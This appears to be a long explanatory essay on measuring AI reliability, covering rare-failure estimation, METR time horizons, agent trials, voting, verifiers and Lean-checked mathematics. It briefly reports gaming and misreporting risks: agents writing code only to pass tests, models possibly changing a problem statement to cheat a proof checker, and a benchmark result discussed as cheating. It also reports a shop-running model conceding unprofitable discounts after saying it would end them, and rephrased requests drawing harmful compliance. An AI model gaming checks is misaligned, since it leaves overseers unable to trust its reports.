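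Testing only one answer per request can make a model look much safer than it is. In one study, researchers gave five models 313 harmful requests each. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, it complied with 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times, it complied at least once with 74% of them.

Small changes in wording greatly affected these rates. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase each request 25 times without trying to make it more persuasive. For one request, Llama-3.1-8B's probability of complying rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28% with the most effective paraphrase. So a precise estimate for one wording is nearly useless for predicting the rate for another. To address this, the researchers estimate the rate for many different requests. Using 30% of their paraphrases, they could predict fairly well the highest compliance rate among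 the other 70%.

Importance sampling works only if the altered model fails in the same ways as the original. If the original has two kinds of harmful answer and the altered model almost never writes one of them, the estimate will usually miss that kind. In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) tested how well various methods avoid this. They generated a billion short responses from a very small model to establish the true rates of behaviours such as swearing, and chose 21 tasks with rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10. No method was accurate with little computation. Those that used little, such as instructing the model to show the behaviour, soon stopped improving, while the accurate ones had to sample the original model a great many times to find examples, which researchers are trying to avoid.

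Another approach breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used it to estimate how often a model's response runs to at least 20,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). They start with 1,000 prompts, keep the 10% that produce the longest responses, generate more prompts like those, and repeat. After three rounds with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 33.5% of the responses reached 20,000 tokens, so the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 1 in 3,000. This took 3,700 responses. The same number of responses to ordinary prompts would have included about one that long.

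Unlike importance sampling, this method needs no access to the inside of a model, so outsiders can use it on commercial systems. It agreed with direct counting in the four cases where Eshra and colleagues compared the two. But their prompts are strings of tokens that a random procedure picks with the help of a small model, and some estimates changed by a factor of up to 100 when they used a different small model. They warn that their figures are not rates for real users and that they haven't validated the method for much rarer events.

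Estimates become less stable as events become rarer. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, compared methods for events with true rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They could do this only with tiny models and a very simple event, the model choosing a certain token next. Methods that searched for inputs leading to that token often found none and gave an estimate of zero. An older method that works on the model's internal activity never gave zero, but its estimates were too high, especially for the rarest events. Parulekar and Liu's own method was closer to the truth on average, but its errors were more scattered.

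Which of these methods is best depends on how much harm each kind of error would do. Parulekar and Liu's method usually did best when they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, the method that overestimated did best. A developer checking for a catastrophic failure might sensibly prefer that method and accept some false alarms.

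More computing power helps measure rare failures, up to a point. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) studied how often a small model trained on children's stories writes something very hard to read. They found events far rarer than 4.2 million ordinary samples could reveal. When they doubled the length of their simulations, some estimates for the rarest events changed by almost as much as the estimates themselves, though they believe the order of magnitude is right. Each analysis took about a billion tokens. Google reports processing around 10^15 tokens a month, or about a billion every three seconds.

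Combining these methods with real conversations is harder. OpenAI has such conversations to replay, but its replays miss failures rarer than 1 in 200,000. The methods that can detect rarer failures have mostly used artificial prompts or tiny models. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations in which a failure is likely, then correcting for the skewed sample, as importance sampling does. They concede that this could still miss failures that arise only when a new model leads people to make new kinds of requests.

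## What does long unsupervised work demand that a conversation does not?

Several things that hardly matter in a conversation matter a great deal in long unsupervised work. When OpenAI replays a conversation to test a new model, the model writes one reply and stops. But an agent that reorganises a firm's customer files over a long weekend may take a thousand actions before anyone looks at the result.

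An agent's actions change files. If it deletes the wrong records, there may be nothing left to restore, whereas a reader can ignore a chatbot's bad advice about duplicate records. The agent also has no user to point out its mistakes as it works.

An agent working unsupervised has to follow instructions for longer than it would in a conversation. If the owner said on Friday that customers who refuse advertising must stay on a separate list, the agent must still follow that rule at the nine-hundredth record on Monday. It also has to judge when to stop or ask, because if it asked about every doubtful record, it would hardly be working unsupervised. Suppose two records have the same name and address but different dates of birth. They could belong to a father and son, or to one man whose date of birth somebody mistyped. The agent could merge the records, leave them alone or wait to ask the owner.

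### Small errors over many steps

If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, its chance of completing a job with 100 steps that must all be right is 0.99^100, or about 37%. This is the same arithmetic as for pass^k, but the agent has to succeed at many different steps instead of at one task repeatedly.

| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
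| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

To do a job ten times as long with the same chance of success, the agent needs about a tenth of the error rate.

This makes long jobs look nearly hopeless, yet people finish them all the time without getting every step right. A programmer writes faulty lines all day, but most of them do no lasting harm because she fixes them when the program crashes. Let *e* be the chance of a mistake at each step, and *r* the chance that the agent repairs a mistake before it does any damage. Over *n* steps:

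chance of success = (1 − *e*(1 − *r*))^*n*

With a 1% chance of a mistake at each of 100 steps, the agent's success depends heavily on *r*:

| Share of mistakes repaired | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| 50% | 61% |
| 90% | 90% |
| 99% | 99% |

An agent that fixes nine out of ten of its mistakes does as well as one that makes a tenth as many and fixes none. In a conversation, the user fixes some of the mistakes, so a system that does well in chats may do much worse on its own, even if it makes no more mistakes per step.

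Some mistakes can't be repaired. Suppose that ten of the 100 steps are emails to customers, which can't be unsent, and that the agent repairs 99% of its mistakes on the other 90. Its chance of success is still only 90%, and nearly all of the risk comes from the emails. It would make sense for the owner to read the emails before they go out and not check the other steps.

The agent also has to notice its mistakes and go back to fix them. In Laban and colleagues' experiment, models that received instructions in pieces tended to adjust an early wrong answer instead of starting again. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, read transcripts of 63 runs and found that newer models adapted to mistakes much better than older ones, which often repeated an action that had already failed. But the agents still seemed to struggle when they got no clear feedback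 or had to go looking for information.

Multiplying the success rates of the steps also assumes that mistakes at different steps are independent. An agent that completely misunderstands one job in a hundred and does the rest perfectly gets 99% of steps right on average, but it also completes 99% of its jobs.

### Measuring tasks in human time

Most real work doesn't divide neatly into steps, so researchers need another measure of task length. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, uses the time a skilled human needs to complete the task. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR's statistical model predicts a 50% chance of success. The 80% horizon is defined the same way for an 80% chance.

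METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. Professionals with an average of about five years' experience attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the human time, and for the others it uses estimates or the times of people who were checking the task. Each agent then makes six attempts at each task, and METR fits a curve to the results. If *t* is the human time and *h* is the 50% horizon, the curve is:

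chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

The number *β* describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people, though it is often mistaken for how long an agent can work by itself. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The human times are for somebody new to the project, such as a freelancer, and an experienced employee might need much less time. Completing many short tasks also doesn't give an agent a long horizon. METR would count 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could divide them up.

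METR chose self-contained tasks that a computer can mark. Agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the work as a whole. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude, so a two-hour horizon on its tasks doesn't mean an agent can do any two hours of office work.

### A half-life for agents

The philosopher Toby Ord suggested a simple explanation for why agents fail more often on longer tasks. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant hazard rate. This means that in every minute of a task, measured in human time, an agent that hasn't failed yet has the same chance of failing. Its success rate then declines like a radioactive substance, with the 50% horizon *h* as its half-life:

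chance of success = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. So an agent can have an eight-hour horizon but not a sixteen-hour one, even when the sixteen-hour task is just two eight-hour tasks in a row.

To find the horizon for a success rate *p*, we multiply the 50% horizon by ln(*p*)/ln(0.5). High success rates shorten it drastically.

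| Required success rate | Share of the 50% horizon | For an agent with a 10-hour half-life |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.32 | 3 h 13 min |
| 90% | 0.15 | 1 h 31 min |
| 99% | about 1/70 | 9 min |
| 99.9% | about 1/700 | 52 seconds |

Ord found that this curve fitted METR's early data about as well as METR's own, with one adjustable number instead of two. He thought this suggested that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them fails the whole task, and that agents weren't very good at recovering from their mistakes. He claimed only that the pattern was roughly true for METR's tasks, not for tasks in general.

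Humans did better on long tasks than Ord's constant-hazard model predicts. Their success rate was about 50% at an hour and a half, so a constant hazard would leave about 6% at twelve hours, but the actual rate was still above 20%. Perhaps people are better at correcting their mistakes. However, Ord pointed out that METR had pooled people of different ability, which can produce the same pattern even if each person has a constant hazard.

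### Do the measurements fit?

Since METR publishes both a 50% and an 80% horizon, we can check the half-life model's prediction. The table shows three of Anthropic's models.

| | Measured 50% horizon | Predicted 80% horizon | Measured 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 33 min | 27 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | at least 5 h 9 min | 3 h 6 min |

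The prediction is close for Claude 3.7 Sonnet but more than three times too high for Opus 4.5. Chance could explain some of the difference, because METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5's 50% horizon runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Even the lowest of those values predicts an 80% horizon of 35 minutes, though, which is still more than 27. (Both figures for Opus 4.5 come from METR's original set of tasks. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set, the model's 50% horizon rose by 11%.)

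The evidence from Mythos Preview is weaker. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours for its 50% horizon, and Blockchain News reports the 80% figure. If the true 50% horizon were 8.5 hours, a constant hazard would give an 80% horizon of 2 hours 44 minutes, which is less than METR measured. But Kwa and colleagues found the same pattern across models, with 80% horizons generally four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, while a constant hazard would make them about three times shorter.

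In February 2026, Ord changed his mind about the constant hazard. His *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* relied on a new analysis that used the Weibull distribution, in which the hazard can rise or fall over time depending on a number *k*. If *k* is 1, the hazard is constant, and if it is below 1, the hazard falls. The estimates of *k* were significantly below 1 for every AI model, at around 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans. Agents therefore do worse on short tasks than a half-life would suggest, and better on very long ones.

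A hazard that falls over time would be good news for long jobs. For example, most failures might come from misreading the instructions, so an agent that begins correctly would usually finish.

### Falling hazard or different tasks?

The same measurements could arise if some tasks are much harder than others of the same length. Suppose an agent has a constant hazard on every task, with a half-life of sixteen hours on half the tasks and one hour on the rest. Its 50% horizon over the whole set is about three hours. The half-life model would then predict an 80% horizon of 58 minutes, but the true figure is 40 minutes. The hazard seems to fall because the long tasks the agent completes are mostly the easier ones.

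Tasks do differ in this way. When METR looked at tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, close to GPT-5's 50% horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proves that a curve like METR's cannot show whether the hazard falls during a task. If *β* is below 1, a falling, constant or rising hazard could produce the same curve, depending on how much the tasks differ. Opus 4.5's two horizons imply a *β* of about 0.6. The same problem affects the Weibull estimates, so values of *k* around 0.6 don't show that the hazard falls.

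Zhao gets around this by running each task more than once. If the hazard is constant, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is exactly as hard as succeeding once at a similar two-hour task. If the hazard falls, the second hour of a task is easier than the first, so two successes at a one-hour task are as hard as one success at a task of more than two hours. If the hazard rises, the equivalent task is shorter than two hours.

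Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model. On METR's original tasks, the results for five leading models suggested that the hazard rises as the task goes on. On the newer set, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times.

This doesn't establish that agents get worse as they work. Zhao's method assumes that long tasks have the same mix of easy and hard steps, minute for minute, as short tasks, and that repeated runs of a task are independent. The data can't confirm either assumption. The hazard could also appear to rise because human time is only a loose guide to how hard a task is for a machine. Settling this would take experiments that vary the length of the same task, such as merging 50, 100 and 200 customer files.

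The differences between tasks are better established. Zhao cites a finding that 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs were unanimous, meaning that the agent always succeeded or always failed, when independent runs would have produced about 60%. A firm whose agent has a five-hour horizon may therefore be able to leave some five-hour jobs to the agent every time and others never, but it can't work out which from the 50% figure.

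### What about 99%?

Few business owners would trust an agent with their customer files if it got one job in five wrong. For much unsupervised work, a 99% horizon (the length of task an agent can complete 99% of the time) would therefore be more useful than an 80% one.

METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, and very short ones. The measurement would also be very sensitive to faults in the tasks. If the marking program for one short task in fifty rejected correct answers, even a perfect agent would score only 98%.

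Without measurements, we have to extend a curve, and the answer depends mostly on which curve we choose. For Opus 4.5, the half-life model gives a 99% horizon of about four minutes. Fitting METR's kind of curve to Opus 4.5's two published horizons and extending it to 99% gives about seven seconds. Nobody should take either figure literally. Ord notes that the Weibull curve fits the data almost as well as METR's but gives a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long, and concludes that these horizons are "deeply uncertain".

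### The trend

Horizons have grown quickly at both success rates. Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon doubled every 207 days and the 80% horizon every 204 days. METR reports that the 50% horizon on its larger set of tasks has doubled every 131 days since 2023.

The 80% horizon has grown about twelvefold in a little over a year, from 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which METR added to its chart in April 2025, to 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos Preview in May 2026. The growth surprised professional forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey that began on 20 April 2026, when the best 80% horizon was an hour and a half. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and Mythos Preview nearly reached that before the survey closed.

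If horizons at different success rates keep growing at the same pace, AI systems will eventually reach high reliability on tasks of a given length, but later than they reach 50% success. Under the half-life model, the 99% horizon is about six doublings behind the 50% horizon, or roughly two years if horizons double every four months. If Opus 4.5's steeper drop between 50% and 80% is typical, the delay is closer to four years. METR expects a similar trend at higher success rates, but nobody has measured it.

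The growth rate is more certain than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, LessWrong, November 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But the horizons rose by 28 to 47% when the analysis accounted for failed human attempts, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's times would change them by a factor of 2.3.

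The same proportional increase in an AI system's time horizon doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) estimated how difficult tasks of each length are for AI systems. Difficulty hardly increases across tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, so extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

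METR's tasks have also become too short for the best models. Only 5 of the 228 take people sixteen hours or more, and METR warns that measurements above sixteen hours are unreliable. In June 2026, METR reported that it could not produce a robust time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Metavert discusses that report under the heading of cheating.

In November 2026, METR published a new version of its time horizon chart that includes much longer tasks and some open-ended ones (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at work that needs judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the tests useful.

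### Shops and freelance jobs

Researchers measure time horizons on tasks that have a clear end and are scored automatically. A few trials have given AI systems work that is more like a job.

In 2025, Anthropic and the start-up Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month, in an experiment called Project Vend. The model chose stock, set prices and answered customers' messages. It lost money, partly because it sold metal cubes for less than they cost and let customers talk it into discounts. When somebody pointed out that a staff discount made little sense because nearly all the customers were staff, the model said it would end the discounts, but it was offering them again within days. Any one of its messages might have seemed reasonable in a short conversation. In a second phase, with newer Claude models and better tools, the shop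 was mostly making a profit by the end of 2025.

Andon Labs also built a simulated version, Vending-Bench, in which each model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for months of simulated time. In the first results, from early 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with about $2,200 on average, compared with about $840 for a human player, but it lost money in its worst run. Every model failed in some runs, often after it misread a delivery date and did not recover. The failures didn't tend to happen when the model's working memory filled up, so a lack of memory doesn't seem to explain them.

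The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. People compare an agent's work with what a paid freelancer delivered and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it. The best agent at the time produced acceptable work on only 2.5% of the projects. Agents have improved a lot since then, so this figure is better evidence of the gap between benchmark scores and finished jobs in 2025 than of what agents can do now.

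### Six days of research

A more recent trial shows which mistakes agents can recover from. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central research questions of two unpublished papers, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One paper was about controlling the personalities that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting changes in the data a model receives. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model credit, rented processors for its experiments and full web access. The researchers who wrote the two papers graded the results as they would a conference submission.

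They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One reviewer called the experiments bizarre. The other objected that the agent had concluded that no useful signal existed after trying only a few without success.

The engineering went much better. The agents ran hundreds of experiments and got rented machines working again after repeated crashes. Once, a new result seemed to overturn an agent's main finding, but the agent checked the statistics and found an error. The agents resolved every technical obstacle except one, a bug in the software that connected them to their tools. Before the trial, 9 of 11 people working with the researchers had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors they couldn't resolve.

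The two agents were far worse at recovering from poor research decisions. One had planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five hours. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, often because of small, weak experiments, and neither fundamentally changed direction afterwards.

A lack of feedback can't fully explain this. The agents could send drafts to an AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper, and it never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. It raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they needed to go back and choose better data or a different method. In the earlier formula, *r* was high for a crashed machine and close to zero for a bad plan, even after the agents had been given good reasons to doubt the plan.

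Both agents also stopped too early. They submitted papers that they had rated below the standard for acceptance, even though they had more than half of their $3,000 left. The papers also exceeded the nine-page limit they had been given, so a conference would have rejected them without a review.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the submissions, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. The researchers also fixed the software bug, extended the deadline by 24 hours and asked for clearer writing, so the runs weren't fully unsupervised. But the rejections are more telling because they came despite this help. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software had nearly all the same problems. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the experiment with newer models.

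### Who steps in?

Companies that use agents every day have begun to publish figures on how often people help the agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the success rates of agents inside the company generally rose between January and July 2026. It also reports that people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

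This figure covers only the tasks that succeeded. If, say, 70% of such tasks succeeded, then fewer than 35% of all the tasks succeeded without anyone stepping in. But an intervention doesn't prove that the agent would have failed without it. A researcher might have changed her mind about what she wanted, or saved the agent an hour by pointing it to the right file. OpenAI also used an AI system to classify the outcomes and excluded the uncertain ones. Still, the company concludes that its agents continue to need a lot of steering, especially on complex tasks.

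These are real requests from researchers, and they seem to be harder than METR's tasks of the same length. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a commentary from November 2026, uses newer data from OpenAI and Google to argue that horizons in real work are much shorter than METR's chart suggests and that the gap is widening. The companies' staff choose which tasks to give an agent and may give it harder ones as it improves, so the company data and METR's chart aren't directly comparable.

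Agents that need help can still be very useful. METR spent almost three months examining Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the estimate very uncertain. Anthropic's staff told METR that they mainly use the models as assistants, and that the models' fully autonomous work still contributes less.

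## Can checking and repetition make unreliable attempts dependable?

People who step in to correct an agent already get good work out of a system that makes mistakes. Perhaps, then, not every run needs to be reliable. If a firm can combine several runs or throw out the bad ones, the overall process may still be dependable.

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out an argument of this kind for computers in the 1950s, when their components often failed. He proposed running several copies of a component and taking a majority vote. The parts that count the votes can fail too, but he showed that if every part's error rate is low enough, the whole machine can be far more reliable than its parts.

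If three runs of an AI system are independent and each is right with probability *p*, the majority answer is right with probability *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*), which is 97.2% when *p* is 90%. The calculation is the same for a machine that has to convince two of the wager's three judges.

| One run is right | Majority of three | Majority of nine |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 35% | 27% |
| 60% | 65% | 73% |
| 90% | 97.2% | 99.9% |

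Voting makes a system worse if it is usually wrong and there are only two possible answers. With many possible answers, the wrong votes may be scattered, so the right answer can win with less than half of the votes.

The answers also have to be comparable. A firm can ask for a payslip total three times and take the most common answer, but it can't do this with birthday poems because all three will be different.

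Voting also doesn't help with a task that a system always gets wrong. The two assistants both averaged 80%, but a vote among three runs would raise the erratic one to 90% and leave the steady one at 80%. In METR's data, 83% of the sets of repeated runs were unanimous, so a vote would not have changed their results.

### When the errors are shared

Software engineers tried von Neumann's idea by having different people write programs to the same specification and letting the programs vote, a method called N-version programming. It works best if the programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether they do.

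Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the tests. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 130 of the million tests. Two or more actually failed together on 1,255 tests, including two tests on which eight programs failed.

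Some mistakes are easy for anyone to make. Four of the programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but can go wrong in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle at the middle point is 180 degrees. The shared faults that Knight and Leveson analysed all appeared at both universities, so they can't be explained by one set of teachers.

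Voting would still have helped a lot. The average program failed 702 times in the million tests. We can calculate from the published counts that three programs picked at random would have failed to reach a majority for the right answer about 37 times on average, about one-nineteenth as often as a single program failed. If the programs had failed independently, this would have happened only about once.

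The experiment used one small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. However, the programmer with the most experience of similar systems also shared several faults with the others. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Knight and Leveson had claimed only that the method may be less reliable than the assumption of independence predicts, not that it never works. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argued that no experiment could justify the independence assumption at very high levels of reliability.

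Voting suits hardware better because parts tend to wear out at different times, as *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* explains, whereas a design fault is there from the start.

According to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), people have begun experimenting again with writing many versions of a program because language models can write them cheaply. But if one model writes all the versions, their sources are even more alike than the students were. Models from different developers may share fewer faults, though they are trained on much of the same text.

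Disagreement between versions can also serve as an alarm. Knight and Leveson describe two programs that control the slats and flaps on the Airbus A310's wings. If their outputs differ too much, the system disconnects and the crew use backup procedures. On railways around Gothenburg, a disagreement between two programs turns the signals red.

A firm could do the same with two runs of an AI system. If each is right 90% of the time and they fail independently, they agree on the right answer in 81% of cases and on the same wrong answer in at most 1%. At least 98.8% of the agreed answers are therefore right, which is better than a vote among three runs. But the two runs disagree in nearly one case in five, and somebody has to deal with those cases.

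### What a check adds

A verifier is any check, by proof, program or person, that accepts or rejects a system's output. Unlike a vote, it can pick out the right answer even when most runs are wrong.

Take a system that is right in 10% of its runs, and a verifier that accepts every right answer but also lets through 1% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 runs, 100 are right and the verifier accepts them all. It also accepts 9 of the 900 wrong answers. So 100 of the 109 accepted answers are right, or 92%. In general, if a run is right with probability *p* and the verifier accepts wrong answers at rate *f*:

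chance that an accepted answer is right = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

| One run is right | *f* = 10% | *f* = 1% | *f* = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| 10% | 53% | 92% | 99% |
| 50% | 91% | 99% | 99.9% |

Improving the verifier can raise dependability about as much as greatly improving the system. If the verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers (*f* = 10%), raising the system's success rate from 10% to 50% raises the share of accepted answers that are right from 53% to 91%. Cutting *f* to 1% while the success rate stays at 10% has about the same effect.

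If *f* is zero, repeated attempts never give the user a wrong answer. A system that is right one time in ten has a 99% chance of producing at least one right answer in 44 independent runs, so its pass@44 is also the user's chance of getting a usable result.

When *f* isn't zero, repeated attempts can make accepted answers less reliable. Suppose an agent is right in 20% of its runs on half of a firm's tasks and always fails on the rest, and the verifier accepts 1% of wrong answers. If the agent tries each task once, 92% of the accepted answers are right, as in the table. If it keeps trying until the verifier accepts something, every task it can't do eventually produces an accepted wrong answer, and only 48% of the accepted answers are right. The firm should therefore limit the number of attempts, and trust an answer that passed on the ninetieth try less than one that passed on the first.

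The rate *f* also depends on which wrong answers the system produces. A test that catches 99% of ordinary programming mistakes may catch far fewer when an agent has seen the test and written code just to pass it.

### A million moves without a mistake

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used voting to complete a task in which a single mistake would have meant failure. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes 1,048,575 moves.

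The researchers gave each move to a separate run of GPT-4.1-mini, a small and cheap model. The run received the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and had to supply the next move and the resulting position. Further runs answered the same question until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. If a run is right with probability *p*, and there is only one competing wrong answer, the right answer gets *k* votes ahead first with probability:

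*p*^*k* / (*p*^*k* + (1 − *p*)^*k*)

For example, if the model makes one mistake in 1,000 moves, running it once per move gives practically no chance of finishing the puzzle. Requiring one answer to lead by two votes raises the chance to 35%, and requiring a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. The necessary lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so much longer tasks need just a few more votes per move.

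The system completed every move correctly, but shared errors were a problem here too. In an early trial of 10,000 moves, two runs never went wrong on the same move. If errors had been independent over the full million moves, the first two votes would both have been wrong on at most one or two of them. This happened considerably more often when the researchers kept every answer they could decipher. They reduced the problem by discarding answers that were too long or in the wrong format, which often came from a run that had gone wrong, but one move still took 18 rounds of voting.

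This is strong evidence that voting can keep small errors from compounding, at least when somebody has already divided the task into small steps. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy, and they note that they were testing whether the model could carry out instructions, not whether it could work out what to do. A short conventional program can also solve the puzzle. In a job such as reorganising a firm's customer files, choosing the steps is part of the work, and if the model misreads the owner's instructions, the mistake could affect every vote.

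### Open problems in mathematics

In mathematics, a computer can check some answers almost perfectly. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs. Its kernel, a small core program, checks that each step follows from the ones before.

The research organisation Epoch AI used Lean to test AI systems on 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed or studied, all still open in August 2026. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra proved one conjecture and disproved another. Its other 66 attempts ended without a verified proof, and the other four models solved none of the conjectures.

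The verifier accepted none of the system's 66 failures, so they misled nobody, even though a 3% success rate is very unreliable by the usual standards. The main cost of the unreliability was money, at about $10,000 for each solved problem.

The verifier has to catch cheating, since a model could change the statement of the problem or assume the result it is supposed to prove. The verifier runs in a separate environment from the model. It requires the submitted statement to be identical to a trusted copy, allows no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones, and rechecks the whole proof with Lean's kernel.

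Adamczewski and Bloom also made less systematic attempts with Astra, many with larger budgets. These attempts brought the total to five solved conjectures and the cost to over $220,000.

| Conjecture number | Attempts that solved it |
|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 |

Repetition helped with the last three, but Astra failed to solve 56 others in two to five attempts each. Some of those may need only more attempts, but others may be beyond Astra however often it tries. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's website, lists 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October. Many of the solutions came from a large release of proofs by OpenAI.

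### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI published that release on 6 October 2026. It contained 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems. If each family answers one problem, about 9% of the problems led to a published result.

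Only some of the proofs had been checked in Lean. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) puts the share at about 42% of the main results, while Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026) counts 162 verified manuscripts out of 722, or 22%. The figures may be compatible, because 42% of 372 families is 156, close to the 162 verified manuscripts.

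OpenAI released 722 manuscripts and withdrew three within a day because of errors, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and the other two relied on it. OpenAI revised 14 others. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the error, but according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI said its own audit found the problems.

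A proof that depends on a wrong sign can't pass Lean's check. For an unformalized proof, readers must rely on whatever other checks OpenAI made, and their *f* is unknown. We can't estimate it from the three withdrawals, because mathematicians had barely begun to read the manuscripts. Andrew Sutherland of MIT, quoted by Infobae, expects that most of the results are correct or fixable but that some of the unformalized proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve.

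The mathematician Alex Townsend thought OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). OpenAI had released only verified results two months earlier. Its model formalized all ten arguments in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* using Lean.

Even after a perfect proof check, a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem and judge whether the result matters, as SiliconANGLE (2026) noted about the ten August results. Scientific American reported that, according to experts, two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. Lean can't detect that, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on who thought of it first.

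### When checking costs as much as the work

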